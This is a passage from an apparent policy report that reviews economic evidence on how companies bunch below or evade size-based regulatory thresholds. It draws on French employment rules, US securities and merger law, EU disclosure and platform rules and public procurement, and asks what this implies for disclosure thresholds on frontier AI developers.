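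Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, reached a much higher figure. They used tax data for 1995 to 2007, with their main results based on about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Their starting point is that firm sizes usually follow a power law: the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^−β, which makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In their model, a permanent cost per employee makes every firm above the threshold smaller than it would otherwise be. That lowers the line above 50 employees without changing its slope. If the lowered line is T times as high as an extension of the line below the threshold, then

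τ = T^(−(1−θ)/(β−1)),

where τ is the cost of an employee as a multiple of the wage, and θ measures how quickly extra employees become less productive (output is proportional to n^θ).

If β is 1.8 (an invented value) and θ is 0.8, the study's baseline, a line 9% lower (T = 0.91) gives a τ of about 1.024, equivalent to a 2.4% tax on wages. If θ were 0.5, which some other economists use, the same line would imply a tax of about 6%. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on θ, whose value has to come from a source other than the firm counts.

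Garicano and colleagues estimated that the actual cost is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP given how rigid French wages are, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. For a firm with 50 employees on average pay, a 2.3% tax comes to more than one salary a year. Gourio and Roys estimated that the same firm would pay one salary when it first crosses the threshold and then a fiftieth of a salary a year.

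### Why the two estimates differ

Gourio and Roys compared their results with a 2013 draft of the other study, which had put the tax at 1.3%. The one-off cost explains only part of the difference. When they dropped it and assumed only a yearly tax, their estimate was still 0.15%, and the model fitted the data much worse.

They gave more weight to the range of firms each study fits. Their own estimate relies on firms with 40 to 59 employees and some facts about how firms grow, while Garicano and colleagues fit the whole distribution. Power laws fit very small and very large firms badly even in countries with no such threshold, so fitting the whole range may count deviations with other causes as effects of the regulation. This is a serious objection to using that method to measure the effect of a single rule at its threshold.

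Gourio and Roys's figure for the one-off cost depends on how fast they assume profits level off as a firm hires, a rate they could not estimate from their data. Across the values they tried, the cost ranged from less than half a salary to about one and a half salaries.

The gap in the economy-wide figures has more to do with wages and new firms than with avoidance. If wages cannot fall to offset the cost, employers hire fewer people and the loss is larger. Gourio and Roys let wages adjust and found that removing the rule would raise output by about 0.27% if the number of firms stayed the same, but by almost nothing if new firms could enter freely.

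### Firms that only declared themselves small

The cluster of firms at 49 employees appears in tax returns, where employers report their own headcount. This number generally doesn't affect the tax they owe, and the tax authority doesn't check it. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) asked whether these firms were really that small.

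Researchers calculated each firm's headcount from social security records, which list every job with its dates and hours, using the same definition as the tax form. In these figures, the cluster of firms at 49 employees disappeared. Many firms had declared a wrong number even far from the threshold, where they had nothing to gain. But the share that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% around the 50-employee threshold.

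The size of the errors suggests that firms underreported deliberately. The share of firms that left out exactly one employee jumped among those with 50, the share that left out exactly two jumped among those with 51, and so on, which brought the declared number to 49 each time. Similar but smaller jumps appeared among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

Askenazy and colleagues tested whether the pile of firms at 49 employees was real and errors in the social security figures had spread it out. If so, some firms that truly had 49 employees would appear in those records with 48, and there would be a matching jump in the share that seemed to declare one employee too many. They found no such jump.

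Under-declaring helped firms avoid having a works council. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the same research, reports that the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% at 50 declared employees. There was practically no jump at 50 actual employees, measured as full-time equivalents, although the law used this measure. Unions and staff could look up the declared number online, but they could not see the payroll data needed to calculate the full-time equivalent.

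The outcome of one dispute over profit-sharing depended on a fraction of an employee. The works council's auditor counted 50.31 employees for November 2004, and the employer's auditor counted 49.98. In 2017, France's highest civil court ruled in favour of the works council's figure.

Much of the pile-up of firms just below 50 employees was evasion, in the terms used here. The distinction also matters for cost estimates, because a firm that has 55 employees and declares 49 has given up no growth. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 49 employees went on to hire about as many people as firms just above the threshold. A model that assumes these firms stayed small will produce the wrong estimate of the rule's cost.

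Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and got similar estimates, because their method relies mainly on the downward shift in the firm-size distribution above 50 employees, not on the pile-up of firms just below that threshold. They blamed the fainter break in the official full-time figures partly on the statistics office's method of compiling them, which left out almost a quarter of jobs. Askenazy and colleagues put those jobs back and still found no break at 50. Their result weakens that explanation but does not rule out an effect spread over many firm sizes.

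Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) found signs of such an effect in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif*, written for France Stratégie, a government policy institute. They first confirmed the contrast between the sources. In tax returns for 2018, 1,213 firms declared 49 employees and 537 declared 50, while the social security data showed no marked bunching just below 50. They then fitted a power law to the social security data, leaving out firms with 30 to 70 employees. The data contained somewhat more firms with 30 to 50 employees than the fitted law predicted, and those firms grew slightly more slowly than others.

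The spike in the tax returns mostly reflects what employers chose to report, but some French firms probably do hold back on hiring, starting well before they reach 49 employees. The effect is modest, and the estimate depends on the power law being the right comparison, which Mikayelyan and colleagues call debatable. They also found no sign in the data that firms grew by other means, such as setting up subsidiaries, buying machines instead of hiring, or taking on trainees and apprentices.

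### What else can mislead

People like round numbers, so firms can cluster at them without any legal reason. Gourio and Roys's data contain 9,486 firms with 40 employees but only 7,575 with 41, and a smaller heap at 45, though no major duty began at 40 or 45. A revenue threshold of $500 million is also a round number, and companies may set it as a sales target or round their results to it. An analyst should check for similar heaps at $400 million and $600 million before attributing one at $500 million to the law.

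Several rules can also share a threshold. A French firm that reached 50 employees took on new duties and could lose help meant for small businesses, such as an exemption from social contributions on holiday vouchers worth up to €400 per employee. Researchers cannot tell from a cluster of firms just below 50 employees which of these changes mattered. The three American state laws share their revenue and compute thresholds, so from 2027 researchers could not tell which law had caused a cluster below either one.

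Firms that never enter the data are the hardest to study. Some close, move abroad or never start up because of a rule, which leaves a gap above the threshold with no matching cluster below it. Others exist but do not have to report. Since 2016, French firms that declare fewer than 50 employees have been able to keep their accounts confidential, which removes information from the side of the threshold where a cluster would form. New York's list of AI developers will likewise omit those below the upper tier, because only developers in that tier must register.

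The opposite problem can arise when firms enter the data for the first time. The pile in California's carbon market consisted largely of firms that were new to the data but may have been operating for years. If more small emitters started reporting around the time the market opened, they could have produced the same pattern even if no firm was avoiding regulation.

### Why the method hardly works for frontier AI

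Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so a band with 100 expected firms will often be off by about 10. An excess of 60 firms is far too large to be chance, but the same 60% excess would be hard to tell from chance in a small band. If N is the expected number of firms, a 60% excess is more than twice the random variation only when 0.6N > 2√N, which requires at least 12 firms. By the same test, detecting a 20% excess requires about 100.

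Frontier AI has far too few developers to measure avoidance this way. If an analyst expected one developer with revenue between $490 million and $500 million, two or more would appear there by chance about a quarter of the time. More models will pass 10^26 operations in the coming years, but that will help less than it seems because a few companies will train many of them, and ten models from one company may reflect a single decision about the threshold.

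Outsiders also cannot measure compute well. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of models, labels an estimate of training compute "confident" if the true figure should be within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10 and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. Even when an estimate of 10^26 operations is "confident", the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. Outsiders therefore could not tell a developer that stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 to stay below the threshold from one that went well past it.

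Errors of this size would hide a pile even if there were thousands of models. Garicano and colleagues simulated firm sizes with different amounts of measurement error. When the error in log size had a standard deviation of 0.5, the law's effect was almost invisible on a graph. If Epoch's factor of 3 covers two standard deviations, the error in its best estimates has a standard deviation of 0.55. In Gourio and Roys's model of French headcounts, the standard deviation was about 0.02.

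Developers know their own compute much more exactly than outsiders do, and a regulator could ask them for the figure. But a developer just over the threshold would be tempted to underreport, like a French employer with 51 staff, and the regulator would need the computing records to check the answer.

### Evidence that works with few developers

When there are only a few developers, an investigator can study each one's decisions directly. The strongest evidence would be internal documents, such as a training plan cut from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.8 × 10^25 operations, with an email that gives the law as the reason. Documents can also clear a developer, for instance by showing that it ran out of chips. But the documents an investigator sees are a selective sample, because companies tend to hand over only what the law compels them to, and a careful company will not put its motive in writing.

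Interviews are a milder version of the same approach. Mikayelyan and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Grandclaude and Nobre, who interviewed heads of small and medium-sized French firms. Some had given up hiring to stay below a threshold, some had found a way round it, such as splitting the firm into subsidiaries, and some had crossed it. A count of firms would not distinguish the first two groups.

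A law is also more likely to have caused a developer's change of plans if the change came soon after the law passed, or was reversed when the threshold moved. New York created a natural experiment in 2026 when it dropped the RAISE Act's $100 million compute-cost test. A developer that had kept its costs just below $100 million for legal reasons would then have had less incentive to do so.

Other changes can coincide with a reform, which makes its effect on avoidance hard to isolate. In French tax returns, the ratio of firms declaring 50 or 51 employees to firms declaring 48 or 49 rose from 0.38 in 2017 to 0.52 in 2022. A 2019 law had delayed most duties until a firm had been above the threshold for five years in a row, which gave employers less reason to under-declare. But Mikayelyan and colleagues point out that the social security agencies began sending firms an official headcount in 2018,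 and employers may simply have copied it.

A comparison group can separate a law's effect from changes that affect everyone. Suppose a developer with annual revenue near $500 million usually makes 10% of its sales in December, and that share drops to 6% in the first year that the revenue test matters to it. At similar developers far above the threshold, the share falls from 10% to 9% over the same period. The general decline explains one of the four percentage points. The developer may have pushed the other three, about $15 million in sales, into January. The evidence for this is stronger if those sales then appear in January's accounts.

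Developers that no such law covers are hard to find, because the state and EU laws also apply to companies based elsewhere. Developers far above or below a threshold are usually the best substitute, since a small change in revenue or compute would not alter their duties. The investigator should also check how often these developers' December sales swing by three points or more. If that happens every few years, a single swing that large at a developer near the threshold is weak evidence of avoidance.

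## What companies have done at size thresholds

There are too few frontier AI developers to learn much from counting them, but thousands of American and European companies have operated near size thresholds for decades. Some lowered their measured size for a single day of the year. Others sold half their assets, went to court or told the regulator that it had counted wrongly.

### Staying below $75 million

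Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of a public company to assess its controls over financial reporting, and an outside auditor to check their assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, measured on the last business day of the company's second fiscal quarter. A company can lower its float by paying out cash, moving shares into insiders' hands or letting the share price fall.

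Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, tested whether companies stayed small to remain exempt. They compared 2,664 company-years from June 2003 to December 2005 with 4,282 from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, using only companies with a market value of $150 million or less. The control group was companies already above the $75 million float threshold, which had little reason to shrink because for most of the period the SEC let a company leave the regulated tier only if its float and revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years. Compared with the control group and the earlier period, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float below $75 million a year later.

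The response was strongest among exempt companies with a float of $45 million or more. Compared with smaller exempt companies, they cut investment by 3.3% of total assets and reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands by about 4%. Exempt companies also seem to have timed their news. The share of bad news in their press releases was 29 percentage points higher in the second quarter than expected from the comparison groups, though this result rests on only 175 company-quarters. Their earnings tended to dip in the second quarter and recover in the third. Gao and colleagues did not try to distinguish managers who wanted to save shareholders money from those who wanted to escape scrutiny.

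Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied three thresholds using public floats from annual reports for 1994 to 2018. Until 2008, companies with less than $25 million in float and in revenue could file simpler reports, and their annual report files were 27% smaller than those of other companies. The second threshold was $75 million, and the third was $700 million, above which a newly listed company has, since 2012, lost a package of exemptions. Floats bunched below each threshold while its rules applied, but not in the comparison years without those rules, and not at three other values chosen as a check. Before 2012, a company that stayed below $700 million gained only 15 extra days to file its reports, and floats did not bunch there, apparently because companies do not bother to avoid such a trivial duty.

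Ewens and colleagues also found higher payouts and more bad news in the second quarter, but disagree with Gao and colleagues about investment. In their data, companies just below a threshold had borrowed more to replace the missing equity, while their investment, total assets and insider ownership did not change significantly. They also doubt that a company can lower its float by reporting weak second-quarter earnings, because it announces them after the measurement date. Gao and colleagues had already addressed this in 2008, noting that share prices usually move before the announcement.

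A third dataset helps to judge between them. Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, used about 161,000 company-years and found 257 more floats between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,334 that a smooth curve predicted. By that count, about one in six companies in the range was there because of the rule. If those companies alone produced an average investment cut of 3.3% of assets across the range, they would have cut investment by about 20% of their assets on average, which is hard to believe even if avoidance was more common in the first years. But with so few companies avoiding the rule, Ewens and colleagues would also have had difficulty detecting a modest cut. Dharmapala's preliminary results show both more debt and less investment at companies that repeatedly reported a float in this range. Companies probably relied mostly on borrowing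 and payouts, with a smaller reduction in investment.

The largest cluster of companies in Dharmapala's data was between $69 million and $71 million, some way below the threshold. Companies cannot fully control their share price on the measurement date, so many seem to have left a margin. An investigator who checked only companies less than $1 million below the threshold would have missed most of them.

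Economists have used this bunching to estimate what the rules cost companies, and their estimates differ widely. Dharmapala's 2016 estimate was $4 million to $6 million per company, in present value. Ewens and colleagues used published estimates of how much a company loses by carrying too much debt. Their final figures for companies near the three thresholds are 1.2% to 1.8% of market value, according to Columbia Business School, or $0.9 million to $1.4 million for a company worth $75 million. The estimates differ largely because they assume different costs of moving below the threshold, which is k in the square-root formula. Ewens and colleagues estimate that the three sets of rules together cost the median listed company 4.3% of market value, but they report that other ways of extrapolating give 2.1% to 6.3%.

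*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2022) is more cautious than the earlier version. It describes the bunching as modest and notes that it does not directly reveal the cost of compliance, because the cost of managing public float is unobservable. The bunching was concentrated in 2003 to 2009 and had almost vanished by 2010 to 2015, even though Congress made the exemption from the auditor's check permanent in 2010. Compliance may have become cheaper, since the first companies to comply had little official guidance and had to compete for a small number of qualified auditors. The added burden of crossing the threshold had also shrunk, because from 2007 exempt companies had to write the managers' assessment too.

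### Keeping accounts private in Europe

Crossing the $75 million threshold mainly meant more work for an American company, whereas competitors can read the accounts of many private European companies once those companies grow past a threshold.

In most European countries, a limited company moves from "small" to "medium" when two of three measures (assets, sales and employees) exceed national thresholds for two years in a row. It must then publish an income statement in many countries and have an external audit in most. Even small companies generally have to prepare full accounts for their owners and the tax authorities, so publication adds very little paperwork. *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) therefore treats avoidance at these thresholds as a measure of what secrecy is worth to a company. No estimate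 of that value exists for AI companies.

One study covers 12 countries from 2003 to 2011, with 503,666 observations within 2% of a threshold. It compares the number of companies just above and just below each threshold while it was in force, and uses the same values in other years as a check. At least 8% of the companies that would have been just above an assets threshold had shrunk to avoid publishing an income statement, and about 4% had shrunk to avoid an audit. Because a company must exceed two of the three size measures, the assets threshold made a difference to only about a third of the companies just above it. Among that third, at least 24% had shrunk. When Britain raised its assets threshold from £2.8 million to £3.26 million in 2009, companies stopped bunching just below the old value.

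The type of information also mattered. A duty to publish a cash-flow statement had no clear effect. A duty to publish an income statement had an effect only from 2007, when a European directive made company filings available electronically. Before that, competitors in many countries had to visit a local registry to read them. Avoidance of audits showed no such change, which suggests that companies were reacting to their figures becoming easier to access. In a random sample of 2,000 filings by British and German companies below the assets threshold, only about 9% voluntarily included an income statement, so there was little unravelling here either.

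Companies that shrank to avoid publishing an income statement gave up about 6.5% of their assets on average. Bernard and colleagues illustrate what that might cost with a hypothetical company that sells its unpaid invoices to a finance firm at a discount and repays debt with the proceeds. They estimate the cost at about 8% of a year's earnings. The company would still sell the same goods to the same customers. Splitting a company in two would lower all three size measures, but in Germany the legal fees alone typically exceed €20,000, and the owner must then keep two sets of books. Bernard and colleagues describe splitting as relatively uncommon.

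They also think that few companies misreport, because tax authorities check the accounts and a German manager can go to prison for false reporting. The French employers who under-declared their staff give some reason for doubt, but tax inspectors have more reason to check assets than headcounts, so the main results, which concern assets, are more reliable than a study of declared headcounts would be. The results for sales and employees are the weakest, because small companies in some countries do not have to publish those numbers and so are missing from the data on one side of the threshold.

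### Leaving the reporting system

Some American companies stopped reporting altogether. A company could deregister its shares if it had fewer than 300 shareholders of record, or fewer than 500 and less than $10 million in assets in each of the previous three years. Investors call this "going dark", though the shares could still trade in less regulated markets. The shareholder limits were easy to meet because the SEC counted a bank or broker that held shares for thousands of clients as one shareholder. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Niagara Corp., a steel manufacturer with annual sales of nearly $300 million, announced it was going dark minutes after reporting healthy growth. Sixty-seven companies went dark in 2002 and 198 in 2003.

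In *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008) compared about 480 companies that deregistered between 1998 and 2004 with companies that could have deregistered but kept reporting. The companies that deregistered were more often in financial distress, and their operating performance had been getting worse. The timing of deregistrations closely followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's decisions on Section 404. The number of companies going private did not increase over the same period. Going private usually requires someone to buy out the public shareholders, so companies seem to have chosen deregistration because it was cheaper.

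Share prices fell by about 10% on average when a company announced that it was going dark. Investors may have concluded that the company's prospects were worse than they had thought, even if leaving saved money, or they may have feared that managers and large owners wanted to escape scrutiny. Leuz and colleagues found support for both explanations. Companies with weak governance and plenty of spare cash were especially likely to leave, and their shares fell further. Few companies kept up even cheap disclosures, such as posting results on their websites, which is hard to explain by cost. The study cannot show which motive drove a particular company, but it suggests that some of the companies whose outside shareholders most needed information were able to leave.

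Other companies never enter the regulated tier. Using data on 21,066 American start-ups with venture capital funding, Ewens and colleagues estimated that removing all the regulatory costs they measured would have raised the yearly chance of a stock market listing after 2000 from 0.95% to 1.4%. That difference accounts for only about 7% of the decline in listings since the 1990s. They found no significant effect on decisions to go private. A company cannot recover the money it spent setting up its reporting systems by leaving, so the cost deters entry more than it encourages exit.

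### Escaping designation as a systemic risk

Regulators of large financial companies have often had to judge whether a change in a company's structure also reduced its risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system. This supervision goes far beyond disclosure and can include extra capital requirements, so companies have more reason to resist it than a disclosure duty. The Council first screened for companies with at least $50 billion in assets but then judged each one individually, so a company could not escape merely by shrinking to $49 billion.

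The Council designated GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm, in July 2013. Two years later General Electric began selling most of the business, partly to concentrate on manufacturing. The Council withdrew the designation in June 2016, finding that GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term funding. It no longer owned an American deposit-taking bank or lent to American consumers and small businesses. These changes made a sudden failure less likely and less damaging. Some of the loans and deposits went to large banks that the Federal Reserve already supervised.

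MetLife, a life insurer designated in December 2014, challenged its designation in court. In March 2016 a federal judge overturned it, ruling that the Council had ignored its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial difficulty, and had failed to consider what designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018. The ruling removed the designation but did not make MetLife's business any safer. The company also separated much of its American retail business, which became Brighthouse Financial in 2017. This made MetLife smaller, but the obligations to policyholders remained, now split between two companies.

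In 2018, Zions, a Utah bank group with about $66 billion in assets, merged its holding company into its bank, keeping the same loans, deposits and branches. The merger alone did not end Federal Reserve supervision. A clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, nicknamed the Hotel California provision, keeps large banking groups that took government money in the crisis under that supervision even if they cease to be bank holding companies. Zions asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council to release it, and the Council agreed. The change probably weakened oversight only slightly, because a separate federal regulator continued to supervise the bank and Congress had already raised the $50 billion threshold that year.

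GE Capital reduced the danger the law was meant to address, while the MetLife ruling and the Zions merger changed only the legal status of those companies. A regulator that looked only at the list of supervised companies would have seen no difference between the three cases, because each company came off the list.

### An advocate's case against financial thresholds

*Regulatory Tripwires* (Zywicki, 2026) argues that size thresholds distort the whole banking market. It claims that banks near a threshold slow their growth, rearrange their balance sheets or merge, and that lawmakers often choose the number without explaining how it serves the rule's purpose. The paper was published by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research group that receives money from companies on various sides of these debates.

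The costs cited in Zywicki's paper are smaller than its tone suggests. Zywicki reports an estimate by the economists Alvero, Ando and Xiao that crossing the $10 billion threshold reduces a bank's annual profit by about 0.41%, and crossing the $50 billion threshold by about 0.11%. The paper also puts the cost of crossing $50 billion at $4.16 million a year. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, because a bank that earns 1% on $50 billion in assets makes $500 million a year, and $4.16 million is about 0.8% of that. On either figure, few banks would give up much growth to avoid the cost.

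Zywicki answers that these are only the direct costs, and relies heavily on the Durbin Amendment, which caps the fees that banks with more than $10 billion in assets can collect on debit card payments. But a price cap takes revenue from every transaction, so the loss grows with the bank's business, whereas a disclosure duty mostly adds a fixed cost. The Durbin experience is therefore a reason to expect companies to try hard to avoid price caps, but it is a poor guide to how hard they will try to avoid reporting rules.

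The claim about mergers is plausible, because a merger can carry a bank well past a threshold and spread the cost over more business. But American banks had been merging for decades before the Dodd-Frank Act. To attribute mergers to a threshold, a researcher would have to show that mergers rose more among banks near the threshold than among banks further away.

Zywicki also cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 as evidence that asset size is an imperfect guide to risk. The bank had about $210 billion in assets, which put it below the $250 billion threshold Congress set in 2018 for the strictest rules. But its failure supports a lower threshold or a better trigger at least as strongly as it supports fewer thresholds. Zywicki is more persuasive in arguing that inflation lowers the real value of fixed thresholds. Banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1970,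 when that sum was worth more than $80,000 in today's money.

### Disputing the count

Online platforms have tried to stay outside a tier by arguing about what the regulator should count. The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits, on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Platforms must publish their own user numbers every six months.

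Telegram reported 41 million users in February 2024. In its next update, it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. The relevant number is hard to determine, partly because the heavier duties apply to services that spread information to the public, so people who use Telegram only for private chats may not count. In August 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that the European Commission was investigating whether Telegram had understated its numbers. The Commission can rely on evidence other than a platform's own figure, but it had not designated Telegram by the end of 2025. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Telegram was slightly below the threshold or evaded the duties by knowingly reporting too low a number, because Telegram holds the data on who opens its public channels.

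Under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU competition law, a very large company takes on extra duties for a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union. Apple argued in 2023 that Safari was three browsers, one each for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. The Commission rejected the argument in September 2023, reasoning that Safari served the same purpose on every device and noting that Apple's own marketing presented it as the same browser. The duties have applied to Safari on all three devices since March 2024.

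Even if Apple had won, the iPhone version would still have been covered, so the dispute was over how much the duty covered. The Commission could also designate services that fell below the user threshold. In April 2024 it designated the iPad's operating system, which had fewer than 45 million users, after an investigation found that many businesses depended on it to reach their customers.

### What authorities stopped seeing

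American merger records show what happens to enforcement once a duty to notify no longer applies. Since 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size have had to notify the federal competition authorities and wait before completing it. In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold from $10–15 million to $50 million. Smaller mergers that harm competition remained illegal, but the authorities no longer received notice of them.

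In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Wollmann compared newly exempt mergers with those that companies still had to report. Investigations of the exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply. Mergers between companies in different industries did not rise in the same way, so a general boom in small deals cannot explain the pattern. Wollmann attributes almost all of the increase to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the new exemption led to the concentration of more than $50 billion of American output over the next ten years.

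The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) describes a study which found that companies manipulate the terms of deals to avoid review. After such deals, product prices rose, and so did the share prices of the buyer's competitors. A merger that only made the buyer more efficient would normally hurt its competitors, so their gains suggest that investors expected weaker competition. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019), a post on ICLE's blog Truth on the Market, had objected that mergers between competitors do not always harm customers, and these findings partly answer that objection.

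The clearest evidence of harm comes from kidney dialysis. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* examined about 4,000 changes in the ownership of American dialysis centres between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only about half of them. The authorities forced a sale of the centre in nearly 90% of the reported deals that would have left one owner dominating a local market, but almost never in similar deals that were exempt from reporting. After exempt deals that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

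Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have brought $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the authorities $10 million. The estimate depends on a model of how companies would have behaved and leaves out their filing costs, though including those costs is unlikely to reverse the result. With about 2,000 exempt changes of ownership, filing would have had to cost more than $1 million per centre to cancel the benefits, and a typical centre is worth only $3 million to $5 million. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond dialysis, where two small centres can make up a whole local market.

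### What carries over to AI developers

The most common responses were financial adjustments that left the business much as it was. About one in six of the companies just below the $75 million threshold made such adjustments, and float across the affected range fell by only about $1.7 million on average. An AI developer cannot replace revenue with debt, but it has similar options. It might delay invoices, or sell through a cloud company and record only its own share of the price as revenue, where accounting rules allow. A regulator should expect these changes before it expects a developer to turn customers away.

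The European accounts suggest that a developer will care most about disclosures that help its competitors. An income statement reveals profit margins, which a company cannot hide. A developer writes its own safety framework and can redact trade secrets, so publishing it should do less harm. A duty to publish detailed evaluation results or how much compute each model used would, more like an income statement, give competitors useful information, and would probably produce more avoidance. If developers learn to comply more easily by adapting one another's frameworks, avoidance may fade after the first few years, as it did at the $75 million threshold.

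Leaving the regulated tier is a less likely response. Many of the companies that went dark, ending their public reporting, were small, slow-growing and did not need new investors, whereas frontier developers are usually raising money and looking for customers. They also cannot undo a training run that has already brought them under the state laws. Large reorganisations were rare even among financial companies facing much heavier burdens, so the present disclosure duties alone are unlikely to make a developer split itself up.

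A developer that releases several versions of a model could claim that each is a separate model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, much as Apple claimed to have three browsers. Like Telegram, the developer would hold most of the data needed to check the claim.

The merger evidence suggests that the exemption itself is a larger problem than avoidance. Half of the dialysis deals went unreported because Congress had exempted deals of their size, and most of the owners probably did not have to manipulate their deals to qualify. AI developers below the revenue threshold are somewhat more visible because they still have the lighter duties. But a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations reports nothing under the state laws, whether or not it planned to stay below that threshold.

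## Duties that bind only government contractors

A government can also require disclosure through a clause in its purchase contracts, which binds any company that signs one. An agency can often change its standard clauses quickly because it doesn't need a vote in the legislature. If a company breaks the clause, the government can end the contract, withhold payment or refuse future business. In the United States, a company that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's losses. A company can avoid the clause by not selling to the government.

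A clause in a government contract binds only the company that signs it, known as the prime contractor, unless the clause includes a flow-down requirement. Flow-down obliges the prime contractor to put the same terms into its contracts with subcontractors. Suppose a consultancy sells an agency a chatbot built on another company's model. Without flow-down, the consultancy must answer the agency's questions about the model even though the developer is not obliged to help.

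A supplier that dislikes the clause can try to avoid it. If the clause applies only above a certain contract value, the supplier can price its offer just below that value or get the agency to split one purchase into two. It can also let a reseller or a separate subsidiary sign the contract, or give up government work. With a split contract or a reseller, the government still gets the product but may learn less about it. If the supplier leaves, the government loses both the product and the information.

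### Contracts kept below the line

The buyer may want to avoid a contract-value threshold as much as the seller does. Purchasing officials have to carry out the longer procedure above the threshold, and they often set the estimated value that decides whether it applies.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose in advance which firms could compete for contracts below new value thresholds. Afterwards, contracts for construction and services bunched just below the thresholds. Contracts for goods bunched less, perhaps because an official can lower the value of a building project more easily than the list price of a printer. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, so saving paperwork was probably not the only motive. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in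 *Discretion and political favoritism*, again found construction contracts concentrated at the thresholds in a study of two later Czech reforms, in 2012 and 2016.

Hungary made a similar change, letting buyers use a procedure with more discretion for contracts below a certain value. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), the number of contracts jumps at the threshold, which indicates that buyers set values to avoid auctions. Szucs used the reform and a model of how agencies choose a procedure, and found that discretion raised prices, led to less productive contractors, and benefited firms with political connections.

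Buyers' responses to these thresholds show that they will manipulate a contract's value. But the thresholds governed competition, not disclosure, so the responses don't show how hard buyers would try to help a supplier avoid disclosure paperwork. Officials have less reason to help if they gain nothing when the supplier doesn't disclose.

The way officials keep a contract below a threshold affects what an investigator will find. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) distinguishes lowering a contract's value from dividing it into several contracts, and finds both in Colombia. If the threshold is $100,000, an official who cuts a $105,000 contract to $99,000 adds to the bunching of contracts just below it. An official who splits a $120,000 contract into two of $60,000 does not, because both are far below the threshold. To detect splitting,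 an investigator has to look for several contracts for similar work between the same buyer and supplier within a short time.

The American evidence is less favourable to strict procedure. Carril (2021), in *Rules versus discretion in public procurement*, studied the threshold below which federal officials can use a simplified purchasing process with fewer rules and less oversight. The government raised the threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 in October 2010, which let Carril study how contracts near each value responded. Contracts bunched at the threshold. The stricter rules changed the size of some contracts and discouraged other purchases altogether, and contracts under closer scrutiny performed worse after the award.

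Carril's results can be reconciled with those from Hungary. Officials who want good value can use discretion to choose a supplier they trust and avoid delay, but others can use it to reward friends. The stricter rules also differed, since the Hungarian reform concerned whether buyers had to hold an auction, while the American threshold triggers a whole set of procedures. Keeping a contract below a value threshold may therefore sometimes do the public no harm.

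A disclosure duty based on contract value could miss some of the government's most widely available AI tools, even if no one manipulated a price. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1, which would have fallen below a threshold of $100,000 or even $10.

### The climate proposal

A government can prevent splitting by counting all of a supplier's contracts together. In November 2022 the Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA, which buys for much of the government) and NASA proposed a climate-disclosure rule that did this. It had two tiers, based on the total value of federal contract obligations a supplier had received in the previous fiscal year.

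| Tier | Federal contract obligations in the previous year | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Significant contractor | $7.5 million to $50 million | Publish a yearly total of greenhouse gas emissions from its own operations and from the energy it buys |
| Major contractor | More than $50 million | Also disclose climate-related financial risks and relevant emissions elsewhere in its supply chain or from use of its products, and set an emissions target that an outside body has validated |

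Small businesses above $50 million had only the lower tier's duties. Some organisations, such as universities and non-profit research bodies, were exempt. A supplier that failed to comply would usually have been ineligible for new contracts.

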